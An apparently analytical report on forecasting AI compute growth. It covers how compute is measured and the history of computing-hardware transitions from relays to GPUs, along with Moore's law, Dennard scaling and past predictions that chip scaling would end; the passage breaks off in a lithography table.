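# Forecasting AI compute growth across changes in computing hardware

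## How AI compute is measured and what counts as a hardware transition

Compute is the amount of calculation that computers perform or could perform. It is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, because developers train a model by running vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations on specialised chips. More compute has generally produced better models, so forecasts of AI progress often start from a forecast of compute. A compute forecast that reaches ten or twenty years ahead assumes either that today's silicon chips will keep improving or that some other way of building computers will take over in time. Testing that assumption requires clear definitions, because several different quantities are called compute and people often use "paradigm" to mean quite different sorts of change in computing.

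### Four quantities

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train a system. The usual definition, as in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, counts only the operations needed to train the final version, excluding failed runs and side experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI, has two ways of estimating this total. One is to count the operations, which its staff do when they know a model's design and training data. For a typical language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of word fragments it processes in training.

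Researchers can also estimate a training run's compute from its hardware. They multiply the chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilisation at 30 to 50 percent for large runs, because chips lose time waiting for memory and the network. Its worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 model that took roughly 2,500 days of chip-time on Nvidia's V100. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30 percent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

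These estimates can be far off. Epoch AI treats its best ones as accurate to within a factor of three and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, to within a factor of about 31. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the later stages of training. Any trend line through the most advanced models depends partly on rough estimates.

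Installed computing capacity is the number of operations per second that all existing AI chips could perform at full speed. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies mostly do not disclose unit sales, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips from reported revenue and estimated prices. The result includes chips that have been sold but are not yet running. It also measures only peak arithmetic speed, and useful capacity can grow at a different rate. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

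Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. It depends heavily on the number format, because a chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits. To compare chips fairly, Epoch AI uses total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts peak speed at 32 bits, a format that modern training mostly no longer uses. The two series can therefore disagree even when both are correct. Neither includes electricity or cooling costs.

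Energy efficiency, measured in operations per second per watt, determines how much computing a given power connection can support. According to Epoch AI, computing capacity at the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, and its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites rose by a little over 40 percent a year, which agrees with the roughly 40 percent that *AI energy use* gives for AI hardware in general. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) pairs the 40 percent with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because growth of 40 percent a year doubles efficiency in about two years, and a 2.7-year doubling time would mean growth nearer 30 percent.

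### The compute identity

One equation ties most of these quantities together:

training compute = hardware spending × operations per second per dollar × running time × utilisation

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' hardware method estimates training compute as training time × number of cores × peak speed × utilisation. The number of chips multiplied by the speed of each equals the money spent on chips multiplied by speed per dollar, because the price of a chip cancels.

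At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI's figures. At 16 bits per number, that is close to 10¹¹ operations per second. A developer who spends $1 billion at that rate gets chips with a peak of about 10²⁰ operations per second, which can perform at most 10²⁷ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of that length delivers 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under.

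The billion dollars covers only the chips, not servers, buildings or power, and the chips remain usable after the run. Epoch AI found that leading chips are used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release. If the purchase price is spread evenly over that period, 116 days of use accounts for about $80 million. The arithmetic was at 16 bits, and the same chips working at 8 bits would deliver about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same money. Epoch AI's database does not adjust for number format, so some of the historical growth in training compute reflects number formats with fewer bits rather than more capable chips.

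When quantities multiply, so do their growth rates, which is why the measures grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives annual growth of 5-fold for the training compute of frontier language models, 2.5-fold for the computing power of newly sold chips and 1.49-fold for performance per dollar, though over somewhat different periods. Training compute can grow faster than the hardware improves because developers buy more chips, run them for longer and use a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth since 2018 shows that the speed of each chip rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Faster chips supplied only about a quarter of the combined growth, measured in logarithms so that the parts add up.

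That quarter matters because other sources of growth have limits. A developer can't use more chips than exist. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that frontier training would reach around 2027. After that, training compute can grow only through more spending, better hardware and perhaps slightly higher utilisation.

The identity is true by definition, but its terms depend on one another. Cheaper operations attract more spending. A radically new chip would probably start with poor utilisation, because programmers would have had years to tune their software to the old chips. A forecaster who changes only the price-performance term will miss both effects.

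### Three levels of change

Price-performance improves for largely unrelated reasons, and it helps to sort them by how deep in the machine each change occurs.

The most fundamental kind of hardware transition is a change of substrate, the physical device that does the switching. In the 1950s computer makers moved from vacuum tubes, which control a current through a vacuum, to transistors, which control a current through a solid semiconductor. This move changed the materials, the factories and the relevant physics.

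A change of manufacturing process keeps the same basic device but alters its shape or how factories make it. For example, chipmakers for years printed their finest patterns with deep ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, but have since moved to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses much shorter wavelengths. Another example is the move between two kinds of silicon transistor, from "finFETs", where the current runs through an upright fin, to "nanosheets", where the controlling electrode wraps all the way round a stack of thin layers.

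Architecture is the arrangement of a chip's circuits. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer works through a few streams of instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally built to draw images, does thousands of similar calculations at once, which suits AI. A CPU and a GPU can come out of the same factory on the same kind of wafer. The industry also separates design from manufacturing. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how a firm such as Nvidia produces files that specify a chip's layout, and a separate manufacturer turns them into circuits on silicon.

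A popular sequence runs from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, but only the first two of these three shifts changed the substrate. The integrated circuit put many transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. A manufacturing advance made this possible, the flat "planar" transistor that Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor invented in 1959. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, lithography specialist Chris Mack divides the period since then into three eras. Chipmakers first put more components on each chip, then made each transistor smaller and cheaper, and then, in an era he saw beginning in 2015, added functions such as sensors. The substrate did not change in those decades, but the architecture did, with the arrival of the GPU and then of chips built for AI alone. The switch from bipolar transistors to CMOS, the type of circuit in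 nearly all processors today, is a borderline case. It replaced one silicon device with another, so it is closer to a change of process than of substrate.

The count matters because forecasters use it as a track record to judge whether the next transition will come on time. Pooling all the levels gives a long run of successful transitions, but most were process changes, where companies with working factories and paying customers improved a product they already sold. That run is good evidence about the next process change, but rather weak evidence that a device unlike the silicon transistor will be ready when silicon stops improving. The sequence above includes only two cases relevant to that question, too few to estimate a rate.

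Some gains from architecture happen only once. AI chips have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, roughly doubling in speed each time the number of bits halved, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. A trend fitted to the past decade includes those doublings.

### What Moore's law counts

Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing hardware, is narrower than its reputation suggests. In the magazine article *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild, observed that the "complexity for minimum component costs" had "increased at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year". He expected the rate to stay nearly constant for at least ten years.

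Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past some point defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Each generation of manufacturing therefore has a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component, and Moore claimed that this number would double. It was about 50 in 1965, and he projected 65,000 for 1975 by extending a line through five data points. According to Mack, Intel was by then preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, so Moore's prediction of a thousandfold increase was off by a factor of two.

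Moore revised his law in a conference speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), which split the past growth into its sources. Since 1959, the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had increased the density of components about 32-fold, which together account for a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Annual doubling required an increase of about 65,000-fold, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly the removal of wasted space between components. Hardly any wasted space remained, and he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the annual doubling to slow to something like "a doubling every two years" by about 1980. This is roughly consistent with the past growth from area and density alone, since a 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling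 every 1.7 years.

Neither version of Moore's law covers speed, power consumption or the cost of a computation. The common claim that computer performance doubles every 18 months comes from Dave House of Intel, who combined the two-year doubling with the increasing speed of transistors. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore as saying, "I never said 18 months." Moore noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit of area. That separate regularity, later known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005, while component counts kept rising.

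Moore wrote about the cost of making a component. The price an AI developer pays for an operation also depends on how many components it uses, how often they sit idle and how much profit the seller makes, which is a lot in Nvidia's case. Price-performance can therefore improve after transistors stop getting cheaper, or stall while transistors are still getting cheaper. Moore's law also covers only integrated circuits, not whatever might replace them.

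### The forecasting question

Moore's two papers forecast hardware in different ways. In 1965 he extended a single trend line. In 1975 he separated the trend into its contributing factors, considered how much further each could go, and predicted a slowdown. He was right, though partly by luck. The memory design he based his argument on proved too error-prone to sell, but ordinary logic chips still settled into a two-year doubling time.

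Forecasters of AI compute face a similar choice over longer spans. They can extrapolate one trend in operations per dollar through any change of hardware, assuming that demand and investment will sustain it whatever the device. They can model each technology separately, usually with an S-curve (slow, then fast, then slow improvement), and have a successor take over as improvement in silicon slows. They must then estimate a start date and a growth rate for a technology that nobody yet makes in volume. Or they can expect progress to slow, which assumes both that silicon is near its limits and that no replacement will be ready.

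The choice matters more over longer forecast horizons. If operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold a year, they rise about 29-fold in ten years. If growth drops to 1.1-fold a year after five years, the ten-year gain is about 9-fold, and a developer could make up the difference by spending a little over three times as much. Over twenty years, the same two paths give gains of about 840-fold and 22-fold, and the developer would have to spend about 37 times as much to make up the difference.

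## How earlier changes of computing hardware unfolded

Extending a single trend through a change of hardware is reasonable if past changes left the trend intact. Since 1940 computer makers have changed the basic switch or circuit four times: from relays to vacuum tubes, from tubes to transistors, from separate transistors to integrated circuits, and from bipolar transistors to CMOS. The useful dates for each change are those of the first working device, the first commercial computer that used it, and the new technology's dominance. Dating dominance always takes judgement, but it means roughly the time when leading manufacturers stopped designing new machines around the old technology.

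### Relays to vacuum tubes

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, and its moving metal limits its speed. A vacuum tube does the same job with no moving parts. Lee de Forest made the first amplifying tube in 1906, and telephone and radio companies used tubes in huge numbers long before anyone built a computer from them. The era of relay computers was therefore very short. Among the 253 computing devices in Nordhaus's (2007) *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the relay machines date from 1939 to 1944 and the first tube machine from 1942.

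Vacuum-tube computers were far faster than electromechanical ones. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer of 1944, did about three additions per second, while ENIAC, which the US Army unveiled in 1946, did about 5,000. Commercial tube computers followed in 1951 with the Ferranti Mark 1 in Britain and the UNIVAC I in the United States. Rymaszewski, Walsh and Leehan (1981) write in *Semiconductor Logic Technology in IBM* that IBM moved from relays to tubes in the early 1950s for performance and reliability. The early 1950s is also a reasonable date for when tubes became dominant in computing generally.

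Vacuum tubes didn't make calculation much cheaper at first. Nordhaus's median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as the median for 1900 to 1939, but the median cost per calculation was only about 3.6 times lower. This comparison is rough because the 1940s group mixes several kinds of machine. The first customers were armed forces, which wanted artillery tables and decrypted messages quickly and would pay for speed. The median cost then fell about 34-fold from the 1940s to the 1950s. That figure assumes that the 1950s cost in Nordhaus's table, $76.40, is a misprint, because his own growth rates fit only $0.76.

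### Tubes to transistors

Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and a group at the University of Manchester had an experimental transistor computer running in 1953. The earliest transistor machine in Nordhaus's data dates from 1956 and the last tube machine from 1961, which suggests that transistors were dominant by about 1960. Rymaszewski and colleagues write that IBM had completed the change by the mid-1950s, but they are describing circuit technology, and IBM was still delivering new tube computers in 1958.

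Early transistors were "hardly cost-competitive" with tubes, according to Rymaszewski and colleagues, but they failed less often and lasted longer. That reliability alone mattered a good deal, because a computer could have thousands of tubes and the failure of any one could stop the work. Transistors also had no hot cathode, so they needed much less power and cooling. Engineers could pack them closer together, which shortened the wires and made the machine faster. By 1959, IBM had a transistorised computer, the 7090, that it rated at about six times the speed of its tube-based predecessor, the 709.

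The change from tubes to transistors also required less new design than one might expect. IBM adapted its first transistor circuits from its tube circuits, using diodes for the logic and replacing the tube with a transistor as the amplifier. Circuits that exploited the transistor's own properties came later, as did the change from germanium to silicon. IBM chose silicon for the logic of its System/360 computers when their development began in 1961. Silicon junctions leak much less current than germanium ones, and a stable layer of oxide grows easily on silicon. Manufacturers could use that oxide to define devices and wire them together, which helped make the integrated circuit possible.

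### Separate transistors to integrated circuits

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a working integrated circuit in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild devised a more practical version in 1959. The first big buyers were American missile and space programmes, where weight and reliability mattered more than price. Commercial computers using the chips appeared around 1965, but many designers still needed persuading. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore's 1965 article began as an internal document meant to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the latest technology in their new computers.

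In 1964 IBM, the largest computer maker, announced System/360, which used half-inch ceramic modules that held separate transistors and their connections. These modules were an intermediate step toward integrated circuits, and IBM did not move its main line to logic fully integrated in silicon until System/370 in 1970. By this measure, integrated circuits became dominant in about 1970.

The delay is understandable because early integrated chips held few circuits. IBM's first integrated products had at most six circuits per chip, and its 1970 chips had about ten. Modules built from separate components could compete with these chips. But integration made each extra transistor cheap and reduced the number of joints that had to be soldered and could fail. By 1980, IBM was putting 1,000 to 2,000 circuits on a chip. Its engineers could not have justified the switch by comparing 1964 products alone,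 because most of the benefit came from later improvements.

### Bipolar to CMOS in mainframes

The fourth transition is the most informative about how much speed can be lost in a change of hardware, because the largest manufacturer adopted the new technology even though it was slower.

A bipolar transistor uses a small current to control a larger one. The fast bipolar circuits in mainframes drew current constantly, and IBM had to water-cool them. A field-effect transistor uses a voltage to control the current instead. CMOS pairs two complementary field-effect transistors so that one is always off and current flows mainly during switching. Frank Wanlass and Chih-Tang Sah of Fairchild demonstrated CMOS in 1963. Field-effect transistors were slow but dense and simple to make, so they took over the cheaper end of the market. Rymaszewski and colleagues wrote in 1981 that computer memories and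 microprocessors used them almost exclusively, while bipolar devices dominated high-performance work. At the time, a field-effect memory chip held ten times as much as a bipolar one but took ten to thirty times as long to respond.

By the early 1990s, high-volume production had made cheap microprocessors very good. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) compares a $1.5 million bipolar IBM system with a $10,000 computer that used Intel's 486 microprocessor. The mainframe had about twice the performance at 150 times the price, or one seventy-fifth of the performance per dollar. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the mainframe's price also included fast memory, high-speed input and output, and an advanced operating system.

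IBM announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and the first CMOS models of its new line in 1994. Single-processor performance fell sharply. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported beforehand that the planned CMOS processor ran at about 70 percent of the speed of a mainframe processor launched in 1982. To compensate, IBM linked many processors together, with plans for up to 192. *IBM's S/390 G5 Microprocessor Design* (Slegel and Averill, 1999), written by IBM engineers, states that the early CMOS systems could not match the last bipolar one in raw speed, and that IBM kept shipping bipolar machines to customers who needed that speed. CMOS matched bipolar performance in 1997, with the G4 generation. The recovery took about three years from the first CMOS model, or four from the last bipolar one.

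IBM's CMOS mainframes took longer to match the best bipolar machine on the market, which was Hitachi's. Hitachi had stayed with an improved bipolar design that included some CMOS on the same chip. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, this design was three to four times as fast as the single-chip CMOS alternative and better value, and it won Hitachi business for three or four years. According to Hitachi surveys cited by Prickett Morgan, a journalist who covered the mainframe trade, about 4 percent of customers were buying 40 percent of the new computing capacity each year, and Hitachi's share of those purchases had risen from its traditional 5 to 10 percent to half. IBM caught up in September 1998 with the fastest version of its G5, which Tech Monitor put at about 150 million instructions per second, against 140 to 150 million for Hitachi's machine.

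The apparent size of the setback depends on the measure. *The IBM System/390*, IBM's own history, describes the 1994 machines as tripling performance and cutting energy costs by 40 percent, which is presumably true of a whole system with many processors. A customer whose work could be divided easily among processors might have noticed no setback, while one with a single long job had to wait until 1997 or buy from Hitachi. In either case, customers kept their software, because G5 processors still ran the instruction set that IBM had introduced with System/360 in 1964.

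### Dennard scaling and its end

CMOS had another advantage, which lasted until about 2005. Its circuits use power mainly when they switch. Each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy needed is proportional to the capacitance times the voltage squared. Multiplying by the number of switches per second gives:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor *k*, power per unit of area stays the same. Capacitance falls by *k* and voltage squared by *k*², while frequency can rise by *k* because smaller transistors switch faster. Power per transistor therefore falls by *k*², but *k*² times as many transistors fit into the same area. In a typical generation *k* was about 1.4, so chipmakers got twice as many transistors in the same area,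 running 40 percent faster, with no more heat to remove.

All this requires the supply voltage to keep falling, but it stopped at around one volt because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control electrode, the gate, passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially, at best by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts at room temperature. In a device that needs 100 millivolts, lowering the threshold by 0.2 volts makes the leakage a hundred times larger. That hardly matters on a chip with a few thousand transistors, but it matters a great deal on one with hundreds of millions.

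With the voltage fixed, capacitance still falls by *k* and frequency still rises by *k*, so each transistor uses as much power as before, and twice as many in the same area give off twice the heat. *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf, 2020) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) names power as the main reason clock frequencies stalled, and raises the possibility that the cost of power would lower them.

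Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on each chip. If a core can run at 80 percent of its usual frequency on 80 percent of its usual voltage, its power falls to 0.8³, or about half. Two such cores use about as much power as one core at full speed and do up to 1.6 times the work. The gain depends on how much of the program can run in parallel. If a tenth of it has to run in sequence, 16 cores speed it up only 6.4-fold, and no number of cores can speed it up more than tenfold. Programmers had previously been able to wait for a faster chip, but now they had to find work that could run in parallel.

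### From CPUs to GPUs and AI chips

Drawing an image is easy to divide into parallel work because a chip can calculate most of the pixels independently. Nvidia began selling graphics processing units (GPUs) under that name in 1999, for computer games. From 2007 it also sold GPUs for general calculation, with software called CUDA that let programmers use them without recasting their problems as graphics tasks. Neural networks suited the same hardware, and in 2012 researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that brought the approach to wide attention. By about 2015 GPUs were the standard way to train large networks, and Google had begun using its own custom chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, in its data centres.

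The shift to GPUs changed only the chip architecture, and contract manufacturers made the new chips in factories that already served other customers. Sales to gamers had funded years of GPU development before AI became a serious market. Nobody had to finance a new kind of factory or sell an immature device at a loss while its manufacturing improved.

Shalf explains that specialised chips had done badly in the past because general-purpose processors were improving so fast that a special design, with its long lead time and high development cost, struggled to keep ahead. For this reason, supercomputer builders had largely abandoned purpose-built machines for clusters of ordinary processors about three decades before he wrote. Specialisation became worthwhile when improvement in general-purpose chips slowed. The rise of AI chips was thus partly a consequence of the end of Dennard scaling, which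 makes it awkward to count the two as separate events.

Shalf also warned that GPUs had given "a one-time jump in performance" without starting a new exponential trend. The price-performance of AI chips has kept rising since then, though partly because of a one-off move to fewer bits per number.

### What the long series show

Case histories can't show whether overall progress slowed during a transition, because one company may have struggled while a rival did well. Measuring that requires a long data series covering many machines.

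Nordhaus measured each device in computations per second, with a person calculating by hand set equal to one. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several. He used addition time up to about 1944, then formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and word length, and finally modern benchmark programs. To calculate cost, he spread the machine's price over its use, with 10 percent interest and 10 percent depreciation a year, and added operating costs. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of cost, allowing its slope to change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The results below are converted from his logarithmic rates.

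| Period | Yearly growth in computation per dollar | Main hardware development |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01-fold | Mechanical and electromechanical calculators, relays |
| 1945–55 | 1.57-fold | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 1.53-fold | Transistors replace tubes |
| 1965–75 | 1.44-fold | Integrated circuits |
| 1975–85 | 1.24-fold | Microprocessors spread |
| 1985–95 | 2.10-fold | Microprocessors improve and CMOS enters mainframes |
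| 1995–2006 | 1.84-fold | CMOS microprocessors |

The growth trend in computing performance changed sharply with the arrival of electronic computing. Nordhaus's test puts the most likely break in 1944, though the data can't distinguish that year from its neighbours. His measure of performance changes at the same time, which might cast doubt on the break, but he checked the linked series by running additions and multiplications on a modern Dell computer. Comparing the Dell directly with hand calculation gave a ratio of 4.7 × 10¹¹, close to the 4.1 × 10¹¹ from the linked series.

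The transistor and the integrated circuit had no clear effect on the trend, as the changes of slope in 1955 and 1965 are smaller than their standard errors. The other strong acceleration, in 1985, came without a change of substrate, and Nordhaus stresses that the enormous gains of the last three decades he studied came from improving one underlying technology. A change of circuit type could have contributed to the acceleration, though, because Intel's microprocessors moved to CMOS at about that time, with the 386 of 1985.

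Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Part of it may come from a change in the mix of machines in his sample. The median machine had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers were displacing larger systems.

*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) restates the results of the authors' 2006 study of computing from 1890 to 2004. Koh and Magee kept only the best performance achieved by each date and fitted an exponential curve with a constant growth rate. Calculations per second rose 36.8 percent a year, and calculations per second per dollar rose 30.9 percent. They found little discontinuity when one technology replaced another. In the talk *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) pointed out that Moore's 1965 forecast continued earlier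 progress of about seven orders of magnitude.

This smoothness comes partly from the method. A list of records can never go down, and it leaves out any new technology that starts out slower than the old one, so it would omit IBM's CMOS mainframes of 1994. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the same data with a model that allowed for correlated errors, and rejected a constant rate of exponential growth for every series it tested. A steadily accelerating curve and two exponentials joined at a break both fitted better, but the data were not enough to choose between them. Nagy and colleagues also declined to interpret such breaks as technological revolutions, as they said Nordhaus had.

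Neither series reliably shows a short pause. Nordhaus's fitted line is continuous by construction, so its slope can change but its level can't jump. At growth of 1.5-fold a year, a four-year standstill would leave computers about five times below trend, and machines of similar date could differ by more than that. He found an IBM supercomputer of 2002 to be about 34 times as expensive per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004, and two years of progress explains only a small part of the gap. The series rule out a transition that held back the whole industry for a decade or more after 1945, but they don't rule out a slowdown of several years.

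The end of Dennard scaling did not immediately slow the decline in the cost of computation. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. For about a decade, then, other improvements made up for the loss of a mechanism that had driven progress for thirty years.

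### How long the transitions took

The table below collects the dates. The years of dominance are approximate.

| Transition | What changed | First device | First commercial computer | Dominance | Years from device to dominance | Years from commercial computer to dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays to vacuum tubes | Substrate | 1906 | 1951 | Early 1950s | About 45 | Under 5 |
| Tubes to transistors | Substrate | 1947 | 1956 | 1960 | 13 | 4 |
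| Separate transistors to integrated circuits | Manufacturing process | 1958 | 1965 | 1970 | 12 | 5 |
| Bipolar to CMOS in mainframes | Circuit type and process | 1963 | 1994 | 1998 | 35 | 4 |
| CPUs to GPUs for AI training | Architecture | 1999 | 2007 (sold for general calculation) | 2015 | 16 | 8 |

The lag from first device to dominance ranges from 12 years to about 45, and it depends heavily on the starting point chosen. Measuring the vacuum tube's lag from ENIAC instead of de Forest's device shortens it from about 45 years to less than ten. Shalf's rule of thumb is that a new transistor takes about ten years to get from the laboratory into mainstream use. That rule is based on the history of the finFET, which was a change of process, so a change of substrate would probably take longer.

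The last column is much more regular, but it doesn't show that a new substrate needs only five years or so, because each of these technologies matured in another market before it took over computing. Tubes were used in radio and telephony, transistors in hearing aids and portable radios, integrated circuits in missiles, CMOS in watches and then microprocessors, and GPUs in games. Customers in those markets paid for the long development that preceded the short final stage. A candidate to replace silicon logic that has no such market would have to mature while competing with the cheapest and most refined switches ever made.

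The table's five rows are weak statistical evidence. If the four changes of switch or circuit were independent trials and all succeeded, the record would be compatible, at the usual 5 percent level, with a true success rate as low as 47 percent. With only the two changes of substrate, the figure drops to 22 percent. Even these lower bounds are too high, because the cases were chosen for having succeeded and were far from independent. The integrated circuit grew out of the silicon transistor, and IBM was central to most of the changes. The table also provides no evidence of how often an incumbent technology reaches its limits with no successor ready, because that has not yet happened to computing as a whole since 1940.

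## How predictions that chip scaling would end turned out

For more than fifty years, engineers have predicted that silicon chips would soon stop improving. If most of those predictions failed, a forecaster has some reason to discount the current ones and extend the trend in compute. The strength of that reason depends on why they failed and on whether people who expected progress to continue did any better.

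Gordon Moore first underestimated and later overestimated how wide silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, would become. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls concluding in Fairchild's early days that wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch would yield no working devices, because crystal quality fell so sharply with size. In 1975 he expected wafers to keep growing at their past rate. A colleague later pointed out that this would have meant a 57-inch wafer by 2000, when the industry was moving to 12-inch ones.

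### The smallest possible transistor

In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) used physics to estimate how small a field-effect transistor could get. In such a transistor, a gate controls the current flowing through a channel between two terminals. A thin layer empty of mobile charge surrounds each terminal, and if the channel is so short that the two layers touch, the gate can no longer stop the current. Adding more dopant (impurity atoms that set the silicon's electrical properties) makes the layers thinner and allows a shorter channel, but turning the transistor on then requires a stronger electric field across a film of silicon dioxide. The film breaks down somewhere above 6 million volts per centimetre. Hoeneisen and Mead allowed half that much, a margin they called arbitrary.

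This gave minimum channel lengths of 0.24 and 0.41 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) for the two transistors in a basic 2-volt circuit. The smallest channels then in production were about ten times as long. A square centimetre could hold about 30 million transistors running at 10 to 30 megahertz. If growth continued at the same rate, the industry would reach the limit within a decade.

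The industry took much longer to reach the predicted limit and then went straight past it. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reports that Intel had moved from 1.0 µm to 0.18 µm technology over the preceding decade. By 2006, dimensions had fallen below 0.1 µm, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, a short history of scaling.

Hoeneisen and Mead explicitly limited their analysis to flat transistors with silicon dioxide under the gate, "as we know them today". Chipmakers later replaced the dioxide with other insulators and stood the channel upright. The paper also gives a more basic bound of about 0.02 µm, or 20 nanometres, the channel length at which the two layers would touch with no voltage applied. This bound leaves out the practical margins and has held up far better.

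They were also right about heat. They calculated that in the ordinary circuits of the day, the smallest transistors would give off about 1,000 to 7,000 watts per square centimetre, and concluded that power would limit those circuits long before size did. They expected complementary circuits, now called CMOS, to escape the problem. The industry later turned to CMOS, partly because of power consumption, according to the museum's history.

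Paul Packan of Intel gave a similar warning about size in the journal *Science* in 1999. The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) reported his concern that designers could no longer control transistors made from fewer than 100 atoms. A cube of silicon 0.1 µm across holds about 50 million atoms, so the figure must refer to the dopants. With so few dopant atoms, chance differences in their number make supposedly identical transistors behave differently. Hoeneisen and Mead had already considered this problem and called for about 170 dopant atoms in the critical volume for a chip with a million transistors. The problem was real, but chipmakers avoided much of it. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), a chapter of the industry's technology roadmap, explains that newer transistors have lightly doped channels and use the gate's metal to set the switching voltage.

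### How optical lithography passed its limits

Lithography has the best-documented series of predicted limits that turned out to be wrong. In this step, a machine called an aligner shines light through a template of the circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. From 1977 onwards, industry experts predicted that light would soon be too coarse to print smaller circuit patterns. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) tried to explain why they kept being wrong, using data on every commercial aligner project up to 1986 and interviews with over a hundred people in the industry.

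The Rayleigh criterion gives the finest detail that an aligner can print:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k₁ covers the quality of the lens, the resist and the factory's process control. In the late 1970s, experts put k₁ at about 1 and thought the aperture could not go much above 0.167. With the usual 436-nanometre light source, the resolution was therefore 2.6 µm. They doubted optical tools could use wavelengths much shorter than 240 nanometres, which put the limit for the whole technology at 1.44 µm.

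The ceiling on the aperture looks like a fact about optics, but it came largely from what customers wanted. A wider lens has a shallower depth of focus, the distance by which the wafer's surface can stray before the image blurs:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Chipmakers in the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. If k₁ is 1, then 0.5 / aperture² must equal 3 / aperture, which gives an aperture of 0.167 at any wavelength. As the need for finer detail grew, factories worked harder to control focus. By the early 1990s the leading factories could work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, which raised the permissible aperture to 0.5.

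The aligners that dominated the market from 1974 to 1980 used mirrors, and mirror systems of that type are very hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Machines that focused light through glass lenses appeared in 1978. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the business soon afterwards and made lenses that experts had thought impossible five years earlier. The accepted limit had applied only to the mirror design. Meanwhile, better resists and process control brought k₁ down to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in the laboratory.

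The table puts these changes through the formula. The last row uses typical values for the immersion tools of the 2010s.

| Assumptions | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | k₁ | Resolution (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of the late 1970s | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
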